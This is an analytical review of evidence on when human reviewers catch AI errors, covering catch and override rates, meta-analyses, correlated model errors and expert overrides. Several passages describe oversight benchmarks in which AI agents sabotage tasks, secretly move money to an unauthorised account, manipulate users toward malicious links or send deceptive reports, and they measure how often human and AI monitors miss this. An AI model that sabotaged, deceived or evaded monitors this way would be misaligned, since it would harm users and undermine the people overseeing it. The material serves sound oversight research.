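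The perfect-selection limit applies only when the final answer has to be one of the two original ones, but a person and an AI can sometimes reach a third. Hemmer and colleagues extend their example with a hypothetical team that gets 16 of the 25 cases right. The team solves 3 of the 8 cases that only the person could solve and 3 of the 5 that neither could solve alone, but gets 2 wrong that the AI had right. That gives a catch rate of 6 out of 13, a false override rate of 2 out of 12, and a net gain of 4 cases over the AI.

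### Mistakes and minutes have different prices

Accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the errors of a tool that looks for brain bleeds are mostly missed bleeds, while the errors that a radiologist introduces are mostly false alarms that lead to an unnecessary second scan. Adding a false alarm is bad, but missing a bleed may be far worse. A fuller rule includes the harm that correcting an error prevents (L), the harm from spoiling a correct answer (S) and the cost of reviewing an item (T), all in the same unit. A check is worth doing if:

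(1 − p)d × L − pf × S > T

A check can lower accuracy and still be worth having if it prevents the more harmful errors. Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. Ignoring reviewing time, the break-even accuracy for the reviewer with a 40% catch rate and a 3% false override rate then rises from 93% to 99.6%. A check can also raise accuracy and do more harm than good. When a clerk reviews payments that a bank's software has held, releasing a legitimate one prevents only a delay, but releasing a fraudulent one may lose the whole amount.

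Reviewing time can matter as much as accuracy. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, ran an experiment in which one AI model checked one-page briefs that another AI had drafted. Each brief had nine figures taken from company filings. The reviewer's instructions priced each lookup at 3 minutes and each error that escaped at 10 hours. Looking up all nine figures took 27 minutes, and an escaped error cost 600, so the break-even error rate was:

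27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%

Checking every figure saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

This calculation assumes that a full check catches every error and spoils no correct briefs. In the experiment, nine lookups caught every planted error, but people may be less thorough. If a full check caught only 40% of errors, it would save time only above an error rate of 11.25%. If the reviewer also spoiled 3% of correct briefs, losing the same 10 hours on each, the threshold would be about 17%.

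A partial check can be worthwhile when a full one isn't. In Lijo's experiment, a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, because the reviewer chose the incorrect figure to look up about twice as often as chance would predict. At that catch rate, one lookup is worthwhile once the drafter's error rate is above about 1.6%. But when the AI reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, switching at close to the 4.5% error rate that its instructions implied.

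Lijo also models a reviewer who keeps checking as long as another minute of checking is expected to save more than a minute of later work. Suppose an error that is present takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. The reviewer should stop when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Reaching that level takes longer if the AI's error rate starts at 20% than if it starts at 5%, but the finished work is equally accurate. A better AI therefore saves reviewing time without making the finished work more accurate, until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and no check is needed. Lijo has not tested this model on people, and it depends on the reviewer knowing the AI's error rate.

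Underestimating how often drafts contain errors can lead a reviewer to check too little. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts had errors, though the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors it let through wasted 135 minutes.

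To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%, a team would need about 67 audited drafts in a row without an error. Lijo's drafting model produced 140 correct drafts, so at these prices the team could have dropped the review, but it could not have known this without doing the audits.

### What the experiments found

The arithmetic implies that adding a person should help where the AI is weak and hurt where it is strong, unless the person is good at telling its errors from its correct answers. The largest test of this using experiments from before generative AI became common is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

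Each result is a Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive g means the combination did better than whatever it was compared with.

On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the measured performance would on average have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

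The average combines very different results. g was −0.27 for decisions, where people chose between options or gave a number, and +0.19 for creating content. The difference between the two was significant, but the result for creating content was not significantly different from zero, and only 34 of the 370 results were of that kind. The difference was larger between tasks on which people alone did better than the AI alone (g = +0.46) and tasks on which the AI alone did better (g = −0.54).

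Someone deciding whether to add a human check to an AI system needs to compare the combination with the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues report this comparison in their supplement. Overall, the combinations were somewhat better than the AI (g = 0.30), but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding a person made results worse where the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.53) and much better where the person was stronger (g = 2.20), which is roughly what we would expect from the break-even rule.

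Two tasks from a single study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong show the difference well, because they used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Human checking lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on hotel reviews and raised it by 17 on birds. In both tasks, the AI alone got 27 of every 100 items wrong. On birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. On hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 4 of the AI's 73 right answers to wrong ones, a false override rate of at least 5.5%.

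We can't work out from these averages exactly how often people caught the AI's errors or spoiled its correct answers. On hotel reviews, they could have caught 10% of errors and spoiled about 9% of correct answers, or caught 40% and spoiled about 20%. The second group would be much better at spotting errors, so it would be more likely than the first to become useful if its members learned to override less. Experiments that report only the three accuracies leave out these two rates, which a designer needs most.

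Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That is plausible, but some of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. If they mostly stuck to their own judgement, the combined accuracy would be close to that of people alone, which loses little unless the AI is better. This would not explain how people and AI together reached 90% accuracy on birds, which requires choosing well between the two.

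### How far the result carries

The AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis are old, and the results changed over the period it covers. The average effect of combining a human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021, then about zero in 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, also notes that the later studies showed no overall effect in either direction. The losses were concentrated among simpler AI models (−0.59), while the effect for deep learning models was close to zero (−0.02). Later studies may have used better designs, different tasks or different models, so we can't attribute the change to any one of these.

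A more important limit for this subject is that hardly any of the experiments divided the work. In nearly all of them, the person and the AI both made the whole decision. Only 3 of the 106 experiments, with 4 results between them, fixed in advance which parts each would do. Their average effect was +0.22, but with so few results the uncertainty is large. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three:

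- Physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on particular features of a patient's movement, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 87% for the AI and 75% for the therapists.
- An AI system classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- An AI system summarised posts and people edited the summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own. But people who wrote summaries from scratch scored 5.8.

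In the first two, the AI was better than the people, and the two together still beat either alone. The third looks most like an ordinary human check. The check improved the AI's work, but people would have done better without the AI's draft.

Average accuracy can also hide the rare failures that a human check is meant to prevent. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an earlier version of the meta-analysis objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they worry about such failures. An error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system but would barely lower average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published paper that including people may be worthwhile if they reduce rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. The referee is right about what to measure, but the objection doesn't show that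 people catch these errors, and how often a person catches common mistakes may be a poor guide to how often they catch rare ones.

### Did newer AI change the picture?

Two years later, the same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they used AI agents to find papers, screen them and extract the results. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

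The overall pattern was much the same as in the earlier meta-analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. These results count against the hope, which the results from 2022 and 2023 had made reasonable, that the losses occurred only with older AI. They aren't evidence that combinations have got worse, because the confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap.

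The new analysis also found that combinations did better when people and AI did different parts of the work, whether compared with people alone or with the better of people alone and AI alone. In 2024 there were only 3 such experiments, too few to tell. But the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers present the finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

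Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone, which is needed to tell whether people improved on its work. The rest can only show whether AI helped people. The automated method may also have introduced mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had an AI model from a different company do the same. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and it found no incorrect figures in the 30 papers whose extracted data it checked. These results are encouraging, but the samples were small.

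Riedl and Weidmann found better results when people could talk with the AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models from 2024. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

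People working with GPT-4o went from wrong to right on an estimated 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%. With Llama, the estimates were 25% and 12.3%. More surprisingly, people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, where choosing perfectly between their own answer and the AI's would have added almost nothing. The exchange itself must have helped, perhaps because the AI's explanation contained a useful step or the person's questions led it to a better answer.

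This is good evidence that studies of one-way advice understate what people and AI can do together. It is weaker evidence about human checks, because the participants were solving problems with the AI rather than reviewing its finished work. It suggests trying a check in which reviewers can question the AI about its answer, and measuring whether they catch a larger share of its errors.

### Dividing the work or checking it

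Fügener and colleagues model two sources of complementarity between people and AI, which call for different designs. *Between-task complementarity* exists when the person is better on some tasks and the AI on others. In their model, more of it favours handing whole tasks to the AI, which frees people for other tasks. *Within-task complementarity* exists when, on a single task, the person tends to follow the AI's advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. More of this kind favours having a person and the AI work on the same task.

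Dividing the work between a person and an AI can raise accuracy even if neither is good at spotting errors. Suppose a job has two equally common kinds of case. The AI is right on 95% of one kind and 65% of the other, or 80% overall. A person is right on 70% and 85%, or 77.5% overall. Giving each kind to whichever is better at it raises accuracy to 90% without anyone reviewing answers.

Combining human and AI judgments can raise accuracy even when it is done imperfectly. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes an earlier model in which, on each kind of case, the combined error rate always lies between the person's and the AI's. A team that was right on 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second would fit that assumption. It would be less accurate than the better party on each kind, but its overall accuracy of 85% would be higher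 than the AI's or the person's.

To test their model, Fügener and colleagues used an image classification experiment from 2019. An AI system had classified 77 of 100 images correctly. One group of 146 people had classified the same images alone, and another group of 160 had done so with the AI's suggestions. The researchers simulated different ways of dividing the images and compared them with having one person classify each image alone:

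| How much the simulated accuracy rose | AI does every image | A person with AI advice does every image | Best mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All data | 8.9 points | 11.7 points | 19.5 points |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 points | 8.4 points | 9.1 points |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 points | 15.1 points | 24.0 points |
| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 points | 9.3 points | 17.5 points |
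| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 points | 14.3 points | 18.6 points |

The best mixture was far better than using the AI for everything when people and the AI found different images difficult, but no better when they found the same images difficult. Skill at telling right advice from wrong made less difference to the best mixture, but it made a person with AI advice considerably more useful than the AI alone.

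When there were as many people as images, the best mixture gave the AI the 64 images it was most confident about and gave each of the next 16 to one person with AI advice. The remaining 20, which were hardest for the AI, each went to about four people without AI advice. Part of the gain came from having several people work on each difficult image, which was possible only because the AI had taken the easy ones. An organisation that used the AI to reduce its staff would lose that part of the gain.

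On the hardest images, the AI's advice was often wrong and people followed it, so withholding it could raise accuracy. When the AI's confidence was 30%, the researchers' fitted estimates of one person's accuracy were about 53% alone and 46% with the AI's suggestion. At 90% confidence, the estimates were 72% alone and 91% with the suggestion.

A third group of 152 people saw the AI's confidence along with its suggestion, but their accuracy was almost the same. They followed less of the wrong advice but also slightly less of the right advice, so the catch rate and the false override rate both went up. For images like these, it would probably be better to have people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, or not show it to them at all.

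## Which errors of strong AI systems do people still catch?

People can correct more of an AI system's errors when their own mistakes overlap less with its mistakes. Two linked studies from 2026 measured this overlap for recent language models. Both had people and AI answer the same questions separately, then counted the questions that the AI got wrong and people got right.

The first study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and 420 lay people on 1,886 questions about factual knowledge, long texts, hard reasoning and deception by AI systems. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. The participants were recruited online from a pool with experience of evaluating AI. They could search the web and use other AI tools, provided they didn't rely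 on AI alone. Three to five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

The researchers dropped one set of simple factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their methods and reported results on the other 952. On those, the AI got 68.9% right and people got 49.9% right. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions (the opportunity), while the AI was right and people were wrong on 27.9% (the risk). Both were wrong on 22.2%.

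| Task | AI right | People right | AI's errors that people got right | AI's right answers that people got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Search: facts to look up | 86.7% | 69.4% | 11 of 24 (46%) | 42 of 156 (27%) |
| QuALITY: questions about long stories | 80.6% | 61.1% | 16 of 35 (46%) | 51 of 145 (35%) |
| BIG-Bench: puzzles and reasoning | 61.6% | 29.7% | 16 of 89 (18%) | 90 of 143 (63%) |
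| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 68.2% | 44.3% | 9 of 28 (32%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert academic questions | 19.3% | 12.5% | 5 of 71 (7%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Hidden Agenda: a tutor that may be manipulating the user | 81.7% | 83.3% | 7 of 11 (64%) | 6 of 49 (12%) |
| SHADE-Arena: an agent that may be sabotaging its task | 57.8% | 42.2% | 14 of 27 (52%) | 24 of 37 (65%) |
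| Web of Lies: an assistant that may be defending a falsehood | 81.7% | 73.3% | 7 of 11 (64%) | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| All | 68.9% | 49.9% | 85 of 296 (29%) | 266 of 656 (41%) |

The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, give the catch rate and the false override rate that would result if people's answers replaced the AI's. For comparison, someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would catch half of the AI's errors and wrongly override half of its right answers.

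The last three tasks in the table are to judge whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues consider deception detection particularly promising for people, partly because SHADE-Arena had the largest opportunity of any task, at 21.9% of questions. But on that task people caught 52% of the AI's errors and were wrong on 65% of the questions it answered correctly, which is no better than guessing at random. People did much better on Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies, although the AI made only 11 errors on each.

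### Which kinds of error

Xu and colleagues also read the questions on which people and the AI disagreed. On FACTS Search, the questions that only people got right needed a single search, such as finding the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced. The AI did better when a question linked several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as the tutor steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address. The AI noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as learning materials. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised signs of everyday fraud, while the AI noticed sabotage within routine work, such as a payment of the wrong amount. These patterns are plausible, but the researchers looked for them after seeing the answers, and some groups were very small. The Hidden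 Agenda pattern rests on about a dozen disagreements.

The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), focused on tasks that resemble overseeing AI. It used 3,957 items from eight datasets and 416 lay raters, with three people answering each item in each condition. It mainly compared people with two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Without help, people got 62.5% right and Sonnet got 65.3%. In 12.7% of cases, the person was right and Sonnet was wrong (the opportunity), and in 15.5%, Sonnet was right and the person was wrong (the risk). Someone who always knew which answer to use would therefore have got 78.0% right.

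The balance between people and Sonnet varied a great deal across the 3,163 items that the researchers kept for testing:

| Task | Sonnet right | People right | Sonnet's errors that people got right | Sonnet's right answers that people got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeAgentBench: should a household robot do this task? | 78% | 85% | 46% | 5% |
| FACTS Search: facts to look up | 81% | 80% | 53% | 13% |
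| CulturalBench: knowledge of different cultures | 73% | 71% | 40% | 17% |
| SHADE-Arena: is the agent behaving suspiciously? | 69% | 61% | 52% | 35% |
| Liar's Bench: is this AI message deceptive? | 47% | 47% | 28% | 31% |
| Attune: which of two replies did the user prefer? | 53% | 46% | 36% | 45% |
| BBEH-Safety: puzzles, humour and ambiguous sentences | 49% | 40% | 22% | 42% |
| Diff-Aware: questions about bias and fairness | 84% | 38% | 44% | 63% |

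People did best on SafeAgentBench. Among tasks that named specific objects and actions, they correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People were also more cautious in general and refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, so part of their advantage may be strictness. A designer could try to get that strictness more easily by instructing Sonnet to refuse more often. People had a smaller advantage over Gemini on unsafe tasks, correctly refusing 20 that Gemini accepted and accepting 8 that Gemini correctly refused.

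On Liar's Bench, people were more lenient than Sonnet. In one group of items, an AI trading agent reported to its manager after receiving insider tips. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and Sonnet correctly judged two that people called deceptive. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed. Across the whole dataset, people were no more likely to disagree with Sonnet when it was wrong than when it was right.

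Each CulturalBench question has several proposed answers to judge true or false, and 93% of the questions have exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. A designer could send people only the questions where the model marks more than one answer as true. It might be simpler to tell the model that usually only one answer is true, and see how many errors remain.

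Shi and colleagues also tested whether the patterns from the first study could guide the division of work. They wrote them into instructions for an AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, which assigned each question to a person or the AI. Overall, the combined answers were about one percentage point less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference well within chance. They were about 5 points more accurate than the AI's on Liar's Bench and 7 points less accurate on CulturalBench.

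The model applied the instructions inconsistently, changing its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. The patterns might still hold if applied better, but for now they are too uncertain to use as general rules about where a person is needed.

### Why not use a second AI model?

A second model costs less than a person and doesn't get tired, but it is more likely to share the first model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured this with a correlation that is 0 if two parties' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.41 between people and Sonnet, and 0.60 between Gemini and Sonnet.

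Sonnet got 33% of the test items wrong. People and Gemini were each about 65% accurate. If their errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, each would have been right on about two thirds of Sonnet's errors, or 21% of all items. The items that Sonnet got wrong and people got right made up only 12% of all items, and the equivalent figure for Gemini was 8%. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

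Models probably share errors because companies build them in similar ways and train them on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for these features. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected because some wrong options are tempting to everyone, but that doesn't explain why it is higher among more accurate models.

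Adding many more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The evidence from forecasting is similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors were also positively correlated, strongly so on one of its benchmarks. That makes sense, since an unexpected event can surprise both people and models.

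### Splitting a question into parts

Both studies tried to help people catch more errors. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of nine subtasks, answer each one, and rate its confidence in the answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total. The AI then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

They tested this on questions where the AI's confidence in its overall answer was low. The numbers are small, so the table gives them as counts:

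| Task | Questions | People alone right | With subtasks right | AI alone right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Three deception tasks | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Accuracy was higher than that of people working alone by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. FACTS Search is the best evidence for the method because its questions consist of separate facts that a person can look up one at a time, and people received nearly half of the subtasks. On QuALITY, people received only 0.5% of the subtasks and the AI scored the same as it had without them, so the gain there is little evidence of whether human checks help.

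On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. These questions require specialist knowledge that the raters lacked, and their parts depend on each other. The AI sometimes answered every subtask confidently, asked for no help and was still wrong. The starting score may also have been too high, because the correct answer was always listed first. People chose the first option 38% of the time on GPQA Diamond, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions.

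The method got all 17 deception questions wrong because the subtasks left out what the rater was supposed to judge. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered things like spreadsheet columns. Hierarchical task analysis is less prone to this mistake because the analyst starts from the goal.

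Shi and colleagues revised the method so that the AI first stated the overall objective, then explained how each subtask served it, and could split unresolved subtasks further. People then saw the AI's confident answers as suggestions and filled in the rest. On CulturalBench, however, the AI answered 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

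### Help that removes useful corrections

In the other, simpler kind of assistance, Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without saying how confident Sonnet was. They hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong. The table compares both kinds of assistance with people working alone.

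| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

With subtasks, reviewers became more accurate overall, but the share of all items on which they could correct Gemini fell from 13.2% to about 8%. A team that measured only the reviewers' accuracy would have concluded that the assistance worked.

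People's accuracy also fell on safety tasks. On detailed unsafe plans for household robots, it dropped from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. People rarely used the alternatives as the researchers had hoped. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune.

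In one item, an AI assistant had told a user that their demographic group was statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, assuming the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three people working alone correctly called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the reply was truthful, and its alternative answer pointed out the earlier assumption. Two of the three people who saw both answers wrongly chose the first.

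The first study found a milder version of this. When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers on low-confidence questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

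Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing the AI's, or showing evidence without a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that showing only the evidence helped people rely on the AI more appropriately when fact-checking.

### Choosing between the two answers

Another way to use people's corrections is a form of routing, which is to keep their answers unchanged and choose either theirs or the AI's for each item. Xu and colleagues based this choice on the AI's confidence and, in some versions, the people's as well. The best version answered 69.3% of questions correctly, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone. Perfect selection would have gained 8.9 points.

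The AI often seemed confident on questions that only people got right. Its average confidence on those 85 questions was 65%, compared with 77% on questions that only the AI got right. The best version sent only 9 of the 85 to people. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI, though it was higher for some combinations. On the household robot tasks and the two deception datasets, two different kinds of routing both missed about 59% of the corrections people could have made, compared with only 3 to 4% on the other datasets.

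### How far the numbers carry

In both studies, how often people could correct the AI depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which an AI model scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%, and another about AI systems that exploit flaws in their reward because it scored 96%. This was reasonable for a study of errors, but it means that 12.7% is not an estimate of how often people could correct an AI system in ordinary use.

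None of the three main models was the strongest available, and we can't tell from these studies whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of a better model's errors. The raters weren't specialists, which matters most for the science questions.

The first study was also too small to show whether routing helps. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points, so the result is compatible with no gain.

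The second study's weakness is its comparisons of assistance. Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions separately and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some groups were also very small. Eleven people gave all the unassisted answers on the household robot tasks, while 43 worked on the same tasks with subtasks. The assistants couldn't search the web, but the models the researchers compared with people could on FACTS Search and CulturalBench. This may explain part of the 26-point fall on FACTS Search when people saw Sonnet's candidates, but it can't explain the losses on the robot tasks, where search would hardly help.

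Some of the reference answers are doubtful as well. For SHADE-Arena, the researchers counted an agent as deceptive only if its sabotage succeeded. A person who noticed a failed attempt would therefore get the item wrong.

Rishub Jain, who led both studies, works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded to develop combinations of people and AI, according to its announcement, *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*. A group with that aim has little reason to understate how well assistance and routing work, which makes the disappointing results more believable.

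### Do experts catch more?

The most comparable data come from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with physicians on 2,133 written cases, using 40,762 sets of diagnoses. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, and the correct one was missing in 34 to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician had listed the correct diagnosis 30 to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55 to 65% of the time.

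One physician caught about the same share of the AI's errors as three lay people in the second study, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Several physicians working separately caught many more, because they missed different errors. As with the lay raters, the physicians' wrong answers overlapped less with a model's wrong answers than other models' did.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) also compared senior experts with a group of specially trained models, using 89 items. The models were right on 62.9% of the items, and the majority of experts was right on 41.6%. The expert majority was right on 13 (39%) of the 33 items that the models got wrong, but wrong on 32 of the 56 that the models got right.

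The experts in these comparisons did not see the AI's answers. When physicians can consult a model, they may not make full use of it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

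The medical results probably also overstate what physicians could add today. The five models Zöller and colleagues tested are much older than those in the 2026 studies, and adding a physician's diagnoses helped the best of the five least. The cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have favoured instructive cases over the common, straightforward ones that doctors mostly see.

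## Do experts improve a good prediction when they override it?

In many jobs, software makes a prediction and a professional can *override* it, either by changing it or by deciding against it. For example, a planner might raise a retailer's forecast of next week's washing powder sales, or a judge might detain a defendant whose risk score favours release. Most research on overrides involves simpler models than today's AI, but much of it is based on professionals doing their real jobs.

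### Why an override can help or hurt

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, who generally favoured formulas over clinical judgement, gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, even if it is a good one, because it doesn't take broken legs into account.

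The broken leg is *private information*, meaning information the person has and the model lacks. A sales planner who has heard that a large customer is about to cancel also has private information.

An override tends to make a prediction worse when the person has no information that the model lacks. The override may be noise, as when a judge treats similar defendants differently on different days. Or the person may give extra weight to a fact the model has already used. For example, a judge might rate a defendant as riskier than the score does because of three earlier arrests, even though the score already counts them. That improves the prediction only if the model gave arrests too little weight.

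When the prediction is a number, the size of the change also matters. If a forecast is 100 boxes too low, raising it by less than 200 brings it closer to the truth. In general, an override helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the model's error. A more accurate model is therefore harder to improve. If its forecast is only 10 boxes too low, adding 25 makes it worse.

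### Sales forecasts

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) collected forecasts from three manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products) and one retailer. Software predicted each product's sales, mostly from past sales. Staff from departments such as marketing and production then met to review the forecasts, using what they knew about promotions, customers and the weather. The manufacturers changed about 70% of their monthly forecasts, and the retailer changed about 10% of its weekly ones.

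The table shows the forecasts they changed. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and the means leave out the most extreme values.

| Change | Median error | Mean error | Changes in the wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 50.6% |
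| Retailer, downward | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% | 20.5% |

Downward changes improved predictions at both the manufacturers and the retailer. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but increased the mean, which suggests that some of them were very wrong. The retailer's upward changes roughly doubled the error, and its planners picked the right direction only about half the time.

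Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference to optimism. Part of it may come from measuring error as a percentage of actual sales, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. But this can't explain why so many upward changes went in the wrong direction.

At the manufacturers, 43% of the upward changes that followed a wrong-direction change were also wrong. If the planners had been right about a rise in sales and wrong only about its timing, their next change should usually have been correct.

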